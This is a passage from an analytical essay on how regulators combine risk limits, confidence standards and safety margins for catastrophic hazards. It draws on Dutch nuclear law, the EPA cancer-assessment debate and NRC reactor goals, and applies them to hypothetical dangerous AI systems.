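These figures assume that the trials are independent and realistic. If the engineers left the same dangerous condition out of every test, 69,000 successes would be little evidence of what happens when that condition arises. For a limit of one in a million a year, the developer would need 3 million years of operation for 95% confidence or 6.9 million for 99.9%. Trials alone can't meet either standard, so requiring the higher one makes no practical difference.

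### An estimate with a wide range

A developer who can't test for the disaster itself usually has to estimate the risk and say roughly how wrong the estimate could be. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk r follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe such an estimate. The true risk is then as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it.

The ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, k, measures how vague the estimate is. If s = ln(k)/1.645, the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median and the 99.9th percentile is e^(3.09s) times the median. When k is 10, s is 1.4, so the mean is 2.7 times the median and the 99.9th percentile is 76 times.

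| 95th percentile ÷ median (k) | Mean ÷ median | 95th percentile ÷ mean | 99.9th percentile ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 28 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 6,800 | 0.15 | 64 |

Suppose the limit is one in a million a year and k is 10. A regulator who uses mean risk would accept a median estimate of up to 1 in 2.7 million. Requiring 95% confidence lowers that maximum to 1 in 10 million, and requiring 99.9% lowers it to 1 in 76 million. Moving from 95% to 99.9% therefore makes the decision 7.6 times stricter. If the limit also falls tenfold, the median has to be 76 times lower than under the original limit at 95% confidence.

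When k is 100, raising the required confidence from 95% to 99.9% makes the decision 57 times stricter, and tightening the risk limit as well makes it about 570 times stricter. Requiring more confidence has a much larger effect when the estimate is vague, so the same two rules could be a modest burden in a field with decades of accident data and close to a ban in a new one.

A developer can also meet a higher bar by learning more. If research reduced k from 10 to 3 and left the median unchanged, the 99.9th percentile would fall by a factor of nearly ten, while the mean would fall by about half. Such research therefore helps a developer more under a confidence rule than under a mean rule, even though the research alone doesn't make anyone safer.

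A confidence rule can also be laxer than a limit on mean risk, as in the earlier example of an unlikely but very dangerous hidden flaw. With a lognormal estimate, this happens to a 95% rule once k exceeds about 220, because the mean is then higher than the 95th percentile. At a k of 1,000, a regulator who asked only for 95% confidence could approve a system whose mean risk was nearly seven times the limit. Even a 99.9% rule is laxer once k exceeds about 26,000.

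Results this extreme depend on the tail of the distribution, for which there is usually no evidence. A lognormal distribution has no upper bound, but a probability can't be more than 1. If the median is 1 in 100 million and k is 1,000, impossible values above 1 account for more than 40% of the calculated mean. Cutting them off would lower the mean but leave it well above the 95th percentile.

### Separate ceilings on mean risk and doubt

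In the examples so far, the factors for the limit and the bar multiply because lowering L changes the claim the developer has to be confident in. It is harder to be 99.9% sure that r is below 1 in 10,000 than to be 99.9% sure that it is below 1 in 1,000.

The factors don't multiply when the true risk r has only two possible values, a negligible one if the safety argument is sound and q if it is unsound. If x is the probability that the argument is unsound, confidence that r is within the limit L is 1 − x wherever L lies between those two values. Limiting mean risk to L caps x at about L/q, and a separate standard of evidence caps x at some fixed figure. The developer has to meet the lower cap.

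For the larger imaginary AI system, with a limit of one in a million and a 99.9% bar, the caps are:

| Risk if the argument fails (q) | Doubt allowed by the limit on mean risk | Doubt allowed by the 99.9% bar | Doubt allowed by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

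The bar makes the decision a hundred times stricter than the limit alone when q is 1 in 100,000, but has no effect on decisions when q is 1 in 100.

The shutdown system from the start of the section shows where the factor of 10 comes from. Suppose the developer relies on a safety argument instead of trials, and the system is certain to fail if the argument is unsound. The original limit of 1 in 1,000 then allows 0.1% doubt about the argument, and the new limit of 1 in 10,000 allows 0.01%. The bar allows more doubt than the limit in both cases, 5% and then 0.1%, so it has no effect. The decision becomes ten times stricter entirely because of the limit.

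The objection about double counting is therefore weaker against separate ceilings than it first appears. Suppose q is always 1 in 1,000, and the regulator requires 99% confidence for events that kill 100,000 people and 99.9% for events that kill a million. On a slope −1 line, the limit on mean risk already produces exactly those standards, so raising the required confidence has no further effect. It does have an effect if q falls in step with the limit. The mean limit would then allow 1% doubt about both systems, but the regulator would allow only 0.1% doubt about the larger one. Even then, the permitted doubt falls tenfold, not a hundredfold.

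### Disaster aversion and the Dutch limit

A regulator can also be strict about large accidents without mentioning confidence at all, by drawing a criterion line steeper than −1. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, explains the preference behind such a line with three risks to a group of 1,000 people:

- **Risk A:** Each person separately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year.
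- **Risk B:** There is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone in the group faces a 1 in 100 chance of dying. Otherwise nobody is in danger.
- **Risk C:** There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 people die.

Each risk causes one expected death. A regulator who wants only to minimise expected deaths should be indifferent between them, while a disaster-averse regulator would rather face A than B, and B than C. The disaster-averse regulator could score each outcome by the square of the number of deaths, so that one accident killing 100 people is as bad as 10,000 accidents that each kill one. The average scores are about 2 for A, 11 for B and 1,000 for C.

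Linnerooth-Buyer reports that many critics find this preference irrational or even repugnant, because it seems to value a life more highly if it is lost along with others. Some of them argue that officials are morally obliged to save as many lives as possible with the money they have. Economists often reach a similar conclusion by looking at individual risk. Each person's chance of death is 1 in 1,000 in all three cases, so people who care only about surviving should be willing to pay the same to remove any of the risks.

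Linnerooth-Buyer doubts that people care only about survival, and distinguishes a dislike of large death tolls from a dislike of having one event decide everybody's fate. Economists more readily accept the first as rational, but Linnerooth-Buyer thinks the second may be easier to defend ethically. A criterion line can represent only the dislike of large death tolls.

Dutch nuclear law contains a disaster-averse limit. Under the decree printed in Staatsblad's *Besluit van 8 juli 2002 tot wijziging van het Besluit kerninstallaties* (2002), the authorities may refuse a licence if the yearly probability of an accident that directly kills at least 10 people outside the site is above 1 in 100,000. The limit covers accidents worse than those the plant is designed to withstand, such as a core melt. For n times as many deaths, the limit is n² times lower. With N for the number of deaths, this is

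L = 0.001/N², for N of 10 or more,

which is a line with slope −2. A hundred deaths get a limit of 1 in 10 million, and a thousand deaths get a limit of 1 in a billion.

The explanatory note in Staatsblad describes these figures as guide values, so the authorities can accept a higher risk in exceptional cases if they give reasons. The note also calls for a very thorough risk analysis for a nuclear power station, and a less extensive one for a research reactor or a waste store, partly because their risks are smaller. Dutch law thus adjusts both the limit and the evidence to the size of the risk. But the stronger evidence is a more detailed analysis, and Article 18, which contains the limit, doesn't require the result to fall below it by any particular factor. A later draft amendment, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Besluit tot wijziging van het Besluit kerninstallaties,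 splijtstoffen en ertsen*, would also let the authorities refuse a licence for breaches of nuclear safety rules, but would leave the limit for groups unchanged.

### Adding a safety margin

Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch limit in their advice on risk thresholds for AI. (They describe the permitted probability as falling exponentially, though it falls with the square of the death toll.) They also say it seems prudent to leave a larger margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms, for example a larger margin for deaths than for injuries. They don't discuss what would happen if a regulator applied a disaster-averse limit and also increased the margin with the number of deaths.

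Suppose a regulator did. The table starts from the Dutch limit and adds a hypothetical margin that grows tenfold whenever deaths do. For comparison, it also gives a slope −1 line that starts from the same point:

| Deaths (N) | Slope −1 limit | Dutch limit | Hypothetical margin | Highest estimate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1 in 100 million |
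| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 100 | 1 in 100 billion |

For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest permitted estimate is 10,000 times lower than on the slope −1 line. Disaster aversion accounts for a factor of 100 and the margin for another 100. These factors always multiply because the regulator divides the limit by the margin. Separate ceilings on mean risk and doubt don't always have this effect.

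A criterion line with a slope of −3 and no margin would give the same result. A developer who saw only the last column could not tell how much of the strictness came from doubt about the estimate and how much from aversion to disasters.

Whether the margin counts severity again depends on why it grows. On the lognormal model, a margin of 10 gives 95% confidence if the 95th percentile is ten times the median estimate. If analysts know so little about the largest accidents that the ratio is 100, they need a margin of 100 for the same 95% confidence. The margin then grows because the evidence is worse, while the standard of evidence stays the same. But if the estimates are equally reliable at every death toll, a growing margin can only reflect severity, which the Dutch limit already counts more than proportionately.

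Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, shows how large the implied weights can become. Høj starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing a single death and works out what each slope implies for larger accidents:

| Deaths in the accident | Weight per death, slope −1 | Weight per death, slope −2 | Weight per death, slope −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 million francs | 7 million francs | 7 million francs |
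| 100 | 7 million francs | 700 million francs | 70 billion francs |
| 1,000 | 7 million francs | 7 billion francs | 7 trillion francs |

At a slope of −2, an accident that kills 1,000 people would need indirect consequences of nearly 7 trillion francs to justify its weight. At −3 the figure is about 7,000 trillion francs, and Høj points out that the world produces less than 100 trillion a year. The comparison is less extreme for the Dutch line because it begins at 10 deaths instead of one. But with the hypothetical margin, each death in a 1,000-death accident would still count 10,000 times as much as a death in a 10-death accident.

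A large accident can do harm beyond its death toll, for example by making a region uninhabitable or bringing down an industry. Høj recommends estimating those consequences directly rather than using the slope as a proxy. This seems right to me for accidents whose consequences are known.

 It also keeps the judgement about harm apart from any allowance for a poor estimate.

### Hazards with more than one size of accident

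The factors above apply to hazards whose accidents would all kill the same number of people. Accidents from real hazards can kill different numbers of people, and a criterion line can then give strange results. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

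The unreasonable conclusions arise because the verdict depends only on the point where the F-N curve is highest relative to the line. The verdict is the same whether the rest of the curve is far below the line or just touching it. Høj points out that two systems can therefore be equally acceptable under a line of slope −1 even though one has 7.5 times the expected deaths of the other, if that one touches the line at every death toll from 1 to 1,000 and the other touches it at only one.

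Disaster aversion doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two systems only just pass a limit line with a slope of −2. One has accidents that all kill 1,000 people, and the other touches the line at every death toll up to 1,000. Even if each accident's death toll is squared to match the slope, the second system does about 13 times as much weighted harm.

Evans and Høj illustrate the inconsistency with two systems, each limited to 1/N accidents a year that kill N or more people. One has an accident that kills 10 people once every ten years on average, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people once every hundred years, so each is exactly at its limit. If one company ran both and applied for a single licence, its limit should be the sum of the two, or 2/N. The combined frequency is 0.11 a year for 10 or more deaths, where the limit is 0.2, and 0.01 for 100 or more, where the limit is 0.02.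 The combined system therefore reaches at most 55% of its limit. The company could increase the frequency of both accidents by about 80% and still pass, although each system would fail if the regulator assessed it separately.

This makes it hard to say in general how much stricter a steeper line or a larger margin is. If a plant's curve comes closest to the line at 10 deaths, tightening the standard for 1,000 deaths might not affect it, but a plant already at the limit for 1,000 deaths would have to make the full reduction.

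Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise expected disutility, which is calculated by multiplying each accident's frequency by a weight for its harm and adding up the results. The total for two systems combined is the sum of their separate totals. A regulator can still be disaster-averse by giving large accidents more weight per death.

Uncertainty about an accident's frequency affects such a total only through the mean frequency. Suppose two accidents would kill the same number of people. One has a frequency of exactly 1 in 1,000 a year, and the other has a 90% chance of being impossible and a 10% chance of having a frequency of 1 in 100 a year. They contribute equally to the total because their mean frequencies are the same. Bedford saw this as a problem for ranking alternative designs, since an F-N curve contains several frequencies and analysts are usually very unsure of them. A regulator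 could use Bedford's separate settings for risk aversion and disaster aversion to compare designs or value a reduction in risk, and would have to choose openly how much weight to give each.

The two settings can still overlap. Linnerooth-Buyer's Risk A could describe a drug known to kill 1 in 1,000 of the people who take it, and Risk B a drug with a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of killing 1 in 100. The mean risk is the same for both, but if 1,000 people take each drug, the chance of five or more deaths is about 0.4% for A and nearly 10% for B. A regulator who treats all the deaths from one drug as a single disaster, and scores it by the square of the number of deaths, already rates B more than five times worse. Adding a separate penalty for uncertainty would therefore partly count that uncertainty twice.

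There is no overlap for a single event that would kill everyone at once, as in Risk C. The chance of losing all 1,000 people this year is 1 in 1,000 whether the yearly probability is known to be 1 in 1,000 or is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 500. Squaring the deaths gives the same score in both cases, so disaster aversion does not already include a penalty for the uncertainty.

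## Should caution go into the estimate or into the limit?

Scientists who estimate a risk can allow for error by choosing assumptions that probably overstate it, or they can report the mean risk and leave the regulator to set a stricter limit. American agencies took the first approach with chemicals that might cause cancer, and the dispute that followed is the closest published precedent for the question of whether AI risk policy counts severity twice.

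In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council tried to separate risk assessment, the scientific work of estimating a risk, from risk management, the choice of what to do about it. The National Academies described that choice as requiring value judgements about acceptable risk and reasonable cost. But assessors often had no scientific reason to prefer one assumption to another. According to the National Academies' later account, the committee made no general recommendation for such cases but accepted that assessors might appropriately choose the assumption that gave the highest estimate of risk. A preference for safety could therefore enter the estimate before any regulator saw it.

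### How agencies arrived at an upper bound

Under guidelines from 1986, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on each chemical's cancer risk, a figure the true risk would almost certainly not exceed. Nichols and Zeckhauser went through the steps its assessors took to reach that figure.

Assessors first estimated how much of the chemical reached the environment, often assuming that factories ran at full capacity. For new dyes they assumed 40 years of use, although the average dye stayed on the market for less than a third of that. Next they estimated exposure, sometimes by assuming that a person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

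The hardest step was estimating cancer risk from exposure. Most of the data came from rats and mice given very high doses, so assessors had to extrapolate to doses far below any that had produced a measurable effect. They normally assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, however small the dose, which often gave a risk hundreds or thousands of times higher than other models did. They then took the upper end of a 95% confidence range, which usually doubled or tripled the figure. Converting doses from mice to people by surface area instead of body weight multiplied the estimate by about 13. Assessors also used the most sensitive strain of animal and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones.

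For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, a group of decision analysts tried just two alternatives for each of three such choices. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

Moderate caution can compound, as in the earlier example, where doubling each of five factors overstates the mean risk 32 times. Suppose each factor follows a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is twice its mean, and assessors use the 95th percentile every time. Each choice has a 1 in 20 chance of being too low, but the final estimate has only about a 1 in 8,500 chance, even though nobody chose so strict a standard.

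Belzer, who worked in the White House budget office, made a similar complaint in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* in 1991. When the workplace safety regulator tried five models for the cancer risk from low doses of cadmium, two gave about 1 in 1,000 and two gave practically zero. No model had better biological support than the others, so the choice of model largely decided whether the risk looked acceptable. Belzer wanted officials who answer to the public to choose the margin of safety openly.

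### Two chemicals

Nichols and Zeckhauser asked which of two chemicals a person should prefer to be exposed to. Chemical A is known to carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000.

B's mean risk of cancer is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half of A's. A regulator who compared upper bounds out of caution would still choose A, because its upper bound is 1 in 10,000 and B's is 1 in 1,000.

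The verdict also depends heavily on which percentile the regulator uses as the upper bound. At the 96th percentile B's risk is 1 in 1,000, but at the 94th it is zero. A standard of evidence has the same defect. With a limit of 1 in 5,000, A would pass and B would fail if the regulator required 99% confidence, but both would pass at 94%.

As a remedy, Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed that scientists report the possible values of the risk with a probability for each, and that officials use the mean. If a chemical has a 90% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 10,000, its mean risk is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the upper bound and nearly twice the most likely value.

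Officials would then account for any special dislike of a harm by giving that harm more weight in the decision. If people dread cancer more than heart disease, officials can count a cancer death for more. Nichols and Zeckhauser compared this to choosing between two reading programmes, one better for poor students and the other better for average ones. An official who cares most about the poor students should place a higher value on their progress, and has no reason to exaggerate how much the programme helps them.

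Exaggeration would do less damage if it were uniform, because officials could still rank hazards correctly. But suppose pesticide A is twice as dangerous as pesticide B, and assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and banning B would push farmers towards A. The National Academies suggested that something like this may have happened when the US banned the sweetener cyclamate and people used more saccharin, although the risks of both were very uncertain.

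Some defenders of upper bounds argued that people are risk-averse. In the technical sense, a risk-averse person might pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is $100. Nichols and Zeckhauser replied that the homeowner accepts the 1 in 1,000 estimate and buys insurance because losing a house would be so bad. Risk aversion also gives no reason to prefer chemical A. A person exposed to either chemical gets cancer or doesn't, so the possible outcomes are the same and only their probabilities differ.

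The argument is less simple when many people are exposed at once. With a million people, A would cause about 100 cancers a year, while B would have a 5% chance of causing 1,000 and a 95% chance of causing none. (Nichols and Zeckhauser give 10 and 100, which don't fit their probabilities, but the ratio is the same.) B still causes fewer cancers on average, but its worst case is ten times worse than A's.

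Nichols and Zeckhauser were "extremely skeptical" that 1,000 deaths in one incident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. They added that even if disaster aversion were justified, it would be no reason to inflate the estimate. They were right on this second point. A regulator who squared the number of cancers would score A at about 10,000 and B at about 50,000, and so could choose A openly without inflating either estimate.

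### The reply from Adam Finkel

In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, adapted from the 1989 law-journal article *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, Finkel accepted that uneven caution could distort priorities. But Finkel thought that critics had confused the chance that an estimate is too low with the estimate's distance from the mean. Many uncertainties in cancer assessment are skewed, with a few possible values far above the rest that pull up the mean. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average radon level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but a randomly chosen home had only about a 20% chance of exceeding it.

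Finkel applied this to the complaint about compounding in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (National Academies, 1994). If the cautious value for each factor is near or below that factor's mean, multiplying more of these values together makes the final estimate less cautious relative to the mean risk.

The earlier calculation with five lognormal factors shows how much uncertainty this requires. Assessors again use the 95th percentile of every factor:

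| 95th percentile ÷ median, for each factor | Final estimate ÷ mean risk |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 32 |
| 10 | 750 |
| 100 | 31 |
| 220 | about 1 |
| 300 | 0.2 |

In every row the true risk has the same 1 in 8,500 chance of exceeding the estimate, yet the estimate ranges from 750 times the mean to a fifth of it. Finkel was therefore right that a very small chance of underestimating the risk doesn't prove that the estimate is exaggerated. But the compounding disappears only if assessors are extraordinarily ignorant about every factor, and the radon data fall well short of that. If radon levels follow a lognormal distribution, a mean at the 80th percentile implies that the 95th percentile is still nearly four times the mean.

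Finkel also noted that assessors commonly ignored chemicals that evaporate from hot water in the shower, and assumed that everyone was equally susceptible to cancer, even though people vary more than laboratory rats, which are bred to be alike. Some of the caution in the estimates might only make up for such omissions. But a general allowance of this kind is hard to check because it isn't based on the size of what was left out.

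Finkel's objection to "best estimates" was stronger. An assessor who reports the most likely value, or the median, ignores how much higher the true risk could be. That is also a value judgement, and it favours the polluter. Nichols and Zeckhauser could accept this because they recommended the mean, which Finkel regarded as the least that a neutral decision-maker would need. The remaining dispute was over whether to go above the mean, and who should do it.

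Finkel illustrated the case for a higher estimate with a traveller who doesn't know how long the queue at the airport will be. Missing the plane is much worse than waiting, so the traveller will allow for a long queue. Finkel's opponents replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* that the traveller would rather hear that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, has a 20% chance of taking 10 to 30 minutes longer, and has less than a 5% chance of taking over an hour. Their version fits the decision better, because a traveller who believes an accurate forecast can still leave early to avoid missing the plane.

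Finkel objected on practical grounds to leaving all the caution to officials. They can't choose a sensible margin unless someone has told them how bad the risk might be, and a fixed multiple of a central estimate would give too much protection against some chemicals and too little against others. Even the mean can't be calculated without studying the high values. This is a good reason for assessors to investigate pessimistic assumptions and report them with their probabilities, but it doesn't require them to present the result of those assumptions as the risk.

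### Default assumptions and rival theories

Both of these essays were appendices to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a review of the EPA's methods. The main disagreement was over the EPA's "defaults", the assumptions its assessors make when the science doesn't settle a question. The committee thought it reasonable to have defaults. Without uniform rules, the National Academies warned, assessors might choose a model based on whether regulating the substance seemed politically feasible. But the EPA had no clear principles for choosing a default or abandoning one.

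Finkel wanted the default to be the most cautious assumption that scientists considered plausible, and wanted it changed only when scientists broadly agreed that the evidence for a change was persuasive. His opponents accepted cautious defaults as a starting point but thought that requiring broad agreement would keep out better science. The committee could not agree and recommended no principle.

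The National Research Council agreed that assessors should describe uncertainty in numbers, but it saw a problem with using mean risk. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a chemical causes no deaths under one and 2,000 under the other. The mean is 1,000 deaths, which neither theory predicts. The council compared relying on that mean to sending relief workers to Alabama because a hurricane will strike either New Orleans or Tampa.

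The storm comparison is a warning against hiding the disagreement, and both appendices likewise recommended showing officials each possibility and its probability. It is less persuasive as an objection to using mean risk to decide on approval. Relief workers sent to Alabama help nobody, whichever city the storm hits, but a regulator who must either allow or ban the chemical can compare the expected deaths from allowing it with the benefits, and 1,000 is the right number to use. The council acknowledged that acting as though 1,000 deaths were certain could sometimes be rational.

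### Did the upper bounds exceed the risks later found?

For most chemicals, nobody can find out by counting cancers. Belzer put an American's lifetime risk of cancer at about one in four. If a chemical added 1 in 10,000 to that, researchers would have to follow about 75 million exposed people before the extra cases exceeded ordinary chance variation by two standard deviations. (They could detect an increase in a rare cancer with fewer.)

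The best direct check on animal-based estimates of cancer risk covers about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke and vinyl chloride, that have reasonable data on both animals and people. Finkel cited a research group that found fairly good agreement, on average, between cautious predictions from animals and the cancer rates in people. This counts against the claim that animal-based estimates are always far too high. But the human data mostly came from workers, whose exposures tend to be much higher than the public's, so the comparison can't show whether risk falls in a straight line down to low doses. Substances with good human data may also be unusually dangerous, which would have made their effects easy to notice.

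Other checks compare one estimate with another, and they point in different directions:

- A study of a coal-fired power station put the EPA's estimate at only the 83rd percentile of the possible values, and the 95th percentile was 2.5 times higher, according to the National Research Council.
- A second study in the same report put the "reasonable worst-case" risk from butadiene at about 0.0015, where the EPA had about 0.1. The council cautioned that this study had compared incompatible models.
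- For formaldehyde, the upper bound at one part per million fell from 1.6 in 100 to 3.3 in 10,000 once assessors used measurements of how much reached the tissues of rats and then monkeys. Finkel's opponents in the National Academies report gave this nearly fiftyfold reduction as an example of what better science can do.

A later estimate for formaldehyde supports Finkel's point about omissions. ProPublica reported that the EPA's official estimate of the average lifetime cancer risk from formaldehyde in outdoor air was about 20 in a million. EPA scientists had also calculated the risk of myeloid leukaemia, but the agency left it out because its staff disagreed about how certain that calculation was. Including it would have raised the total to 77 in a million. An estimate can therefore be cautious at one step and still omit most of the calculated risk at another.

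Upper bounds were therefore too high in some cases, but the evidence doesn't support a general correction factor. Following a standard procedure also doesn't guarantee a consistent amount of caution. The EPA lowered its potency estimate for methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of nine, but Finkel cited an analysis showing that the agency might have had to raise the figure by 50% to get a 95th-percentile estimate.

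### What the agencies did next

The EPA responded to the council by proposing new cancer guidelines (EPA 1996) and later issued the final version (EPA 2005). These are still its most recent, according to *Adios, IRIS*, an article from ACSH, an advocacy group that favours reform. In a draft bulletin, the White House budget office also asked agencies to report a range of plausible risks and a central estimate, according to a National Academies review.

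The dispute reopened in the mid-2020s. In December 2025 the EPA proposed to treat formaldehyde as having a threshold below which it causes no cancer. The change would nearly double the concentration the agency considers safe. ProPublica reported that two of the officials involved had worked for the chemical industry's main trade group. The EPA said it was correcting flawed analysis.

A broader change came on 27 April 2026, when the EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, sent senior staff a memo titled *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026). He objected to the way cautious assumptions "stacked on top of each other" in the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which had assessed the toxicity of chemicals for the whole agency. His main example was ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Critics had said that the IRIS value for it was at least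 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body.

That comparison doesn't show that IRIS overstated the risk by a factor of 10,000, because a small extra exposure could add a small risk to whatever risk the natural level already causes. Fotouhi's other figure is more informative. According to an EPA proposal from March 2026, two cautious choices, one about the dose-response model and one about the confidence limit, had together made the IRIS value up to five times too strict. California's scientists reached a different view. Borst (2026), in *Calif. steps up chemical reviews amid EPA program demise*, reported that the director of the state's assessment office called its new draft figure for ethylene oxide "very similar" to the one from IRIS.

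Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report the mean risk and officials to add any caution afterwards. Fotouhi saw the same problem but instead moved the assessments into the offices that write the regulations, arguing that choices such as the size of an uncertainty factor are partly matters of policy and depend on each office's legal duties. The memo doesn't tell those offices to report mean risks. According to ProPublica, the agency had kept IRIS apart from those offices to protect its science from industry influence.

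The move may also make estimates harder to compare. Nichols and Zeckhauser had said that priorities become distorted partly because parts of the same agency use different methods. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, expected different models and assumptions to create uncertainty about which values apply.

### From carcinogens to catastrophes

The argument about chemicals A and B applies fully to a single catastrophe with a fixed death toll, because such an event, like Linnerooth-Buyer's Risk C, either happens or doesn't.

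The argument about compounding also applies here. Suppose analysts estimate the risk from each of the two imaginary AI systems by multiplying five factors, and each system's mean risk is a tenth of its limit. They use the mean of each factor for the system that could kill 100,000 people, but double every factor for the one that could kill a million, because the stakes are higher. The second estimate is then 3.2 times its limit, so the system fails. That limit was already ten times lower because of the extra deaths, so the analysts have counted them again in the estimate, where the regulator may not notice.

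Upper bounds work much worse for such systems than for chemicals. For the larger AI system in the original example, with its 1% chance of a hidden flaw, the mean is about eleven times the 95th percentile, so the kind of upper bound that cancer regulators prefer would be less cautious than the mean. The skewed uncertainty Finkel warned about overturned the case against compounding only when the numbers were extreme, but for a rare catastrophe a 1% doubt can be enough. At the other extreme, an assessor who refuses to rule anything out would put the upper bound at 1, and no system could pass.

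Nichols and Zeckhauser's remedy is also harder to apply to AI. They admitted that several steps in cancer assessment had no objective way to assign probabilities, and that agencies would have to ask a number of experts for subjective ones. Cancer researchers at least had animal tests, and human data on some substances to compare them with. For a catastrophe that has never happened, assessors may have to rely on subjective judgement to estimate both how likely the safety argument is to fail and the risk if it does. The mean is then no more reliable than those judgements, though an upper bound based on them would be no better.

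Cancer regulators also make many similar decisions. The National Research Council noted that accepting errors in both directions might work best over many decisions, because too much protection in one case can offset too little in another. A regulator deciding about an event that could end a society may not make enough such decisions for the errors to offset each other. That might justify more caution than the mean risk implies, but the regulator would have to defend the extra caution as a preference about how to decide, and the analysts would still have no reason to report a higher risk than they believe.

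## How do nuclear, aviation and dam regulators handle severity and uncertainty together?

Cancer regulators build much of their caution into the risk estimate. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and dams usually compare a central estimate with the limit and allow for uncertainty in other ways, such as additional barriers, stricter development methods or further study. Few of these measures are quantified, so it is not obvious whether they count severity again.

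### Nuclear reactors

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals that set the acceptable risk from nuclear plants at 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. Calculating deaths directly would add uncertainty, so the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers proposed changes to existing plants, instead uses the frequency of damage to the reactor core and the frequency of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

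| Per reactor, per year | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the total frequency | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Largest increase normally considered | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Increase small enough to consider without calculating the total | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

The limits reflect severity by being ten times lower for the more dangerous event. When a reactor is shut down and its containment is not working, core damage is more likely to lead to a release, so licensees may use a core damage limit of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

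For both events, the NRC compares the mean with the limit. *Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making* (Ferrante, 2026), a workshop presentation from the Electric Power Research Institute, also calls the mean the most significant number for decisions.

A limit on mean risk implies a minimum level of confidence in a safety argument. Suppose a nuclear plant's owner wants to test some pumps less often. The added risk of core damage is negligible if the owner's safety argument is sound, and 5 in 100,000 a year if it is unsound. To keep the mean increase within a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the owner needs at least 80% confidence in the argument. The general formula is 1 − L/q, where L is the limit and q is the added risk if the argument is unsound. If the containment would hold in nine out of ten cases of core damage, an unsound argument would mean 5 more large releases per million years. The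 limit on those is 1 per million years, so the owner again needs 80% confidence, although a large release is worse than core damage alone.

The bar stays the same only because the containment would still work if the argument about the pumps were wrong. If the same flaw also disabled the containment, q would be 5 in 100,000 for both events, and the bar for large releases would be 98%.

The NRC tries to prevent this through defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that don't all depend on each other. A licensee has to consider whether a change could allow a single cause to make several barriers fail. The barriers can't always be completely independent, because some accidents, such as the rupture of a steam generator tube, threaten more than one at once. In plants licensed under newer rules, the containment should stay leaktight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in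 the more likely severe accidents.

### What the reactor model gets wrong or leaves out

The mean includes only the uncertainties analysts put into the model, and some of the model's formulas may be badly wrong. In one comparison from the NRC's lecture, fire typically spread along cables about 15 times faster in experiments than a formula predicted, with a 90% range of about 4 to 57 times.

The NRC therefore asks licensees to test the result against other assumptions that are at least as well founded. Suppose a licensee gives an 80% probability to a model in which a change adds 4 core-damage accidents per million years, and a 20% probability to a model in which it adds 20. The mean increase is 7.2, within the limit of 10, but the second model's figure is twice the limit. The licensee might then have to explain why that model doesn't fit the plant, or offer further safeguards or monitoring.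 This check is stricter than a test on the mean, but it applies equally to core damage and large releases.

Licensees also have to provide more detail as their results get closer to the limit. When a result is far below it, a simple worst-case calculation may be enough. This fits the formula for mean risk, in which the required confidence rises as the claimed risk approaches the limit. Severity affects these requirements only through its effect on the limit.

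Some contributions to risk are missing from the model. The NRC's lecture lists sabotage, design errors, mistaken actions by operators and the influence of a plant's organisation. In NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty, the NRC says it needs to understand how to address such gaps when making a decision. Regulatory Guide 1.174 lets a licensee extend the analysis, argue that the missing contributions don't matter, or accept a stricter limit.

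None of these options works for failures that nobody has thought of. Ferrante says analysts assume defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring will handle them. The assumption may be reasonable, but it means nobody can say how much unmodelled risk the extra barriers are supposed to offset. If a plant has a very low mean risk, a regulator who insists on keeping a barrier might be allowing for a large omission from the risk analysis, or might just be stricter because a meltdown would be terrible.

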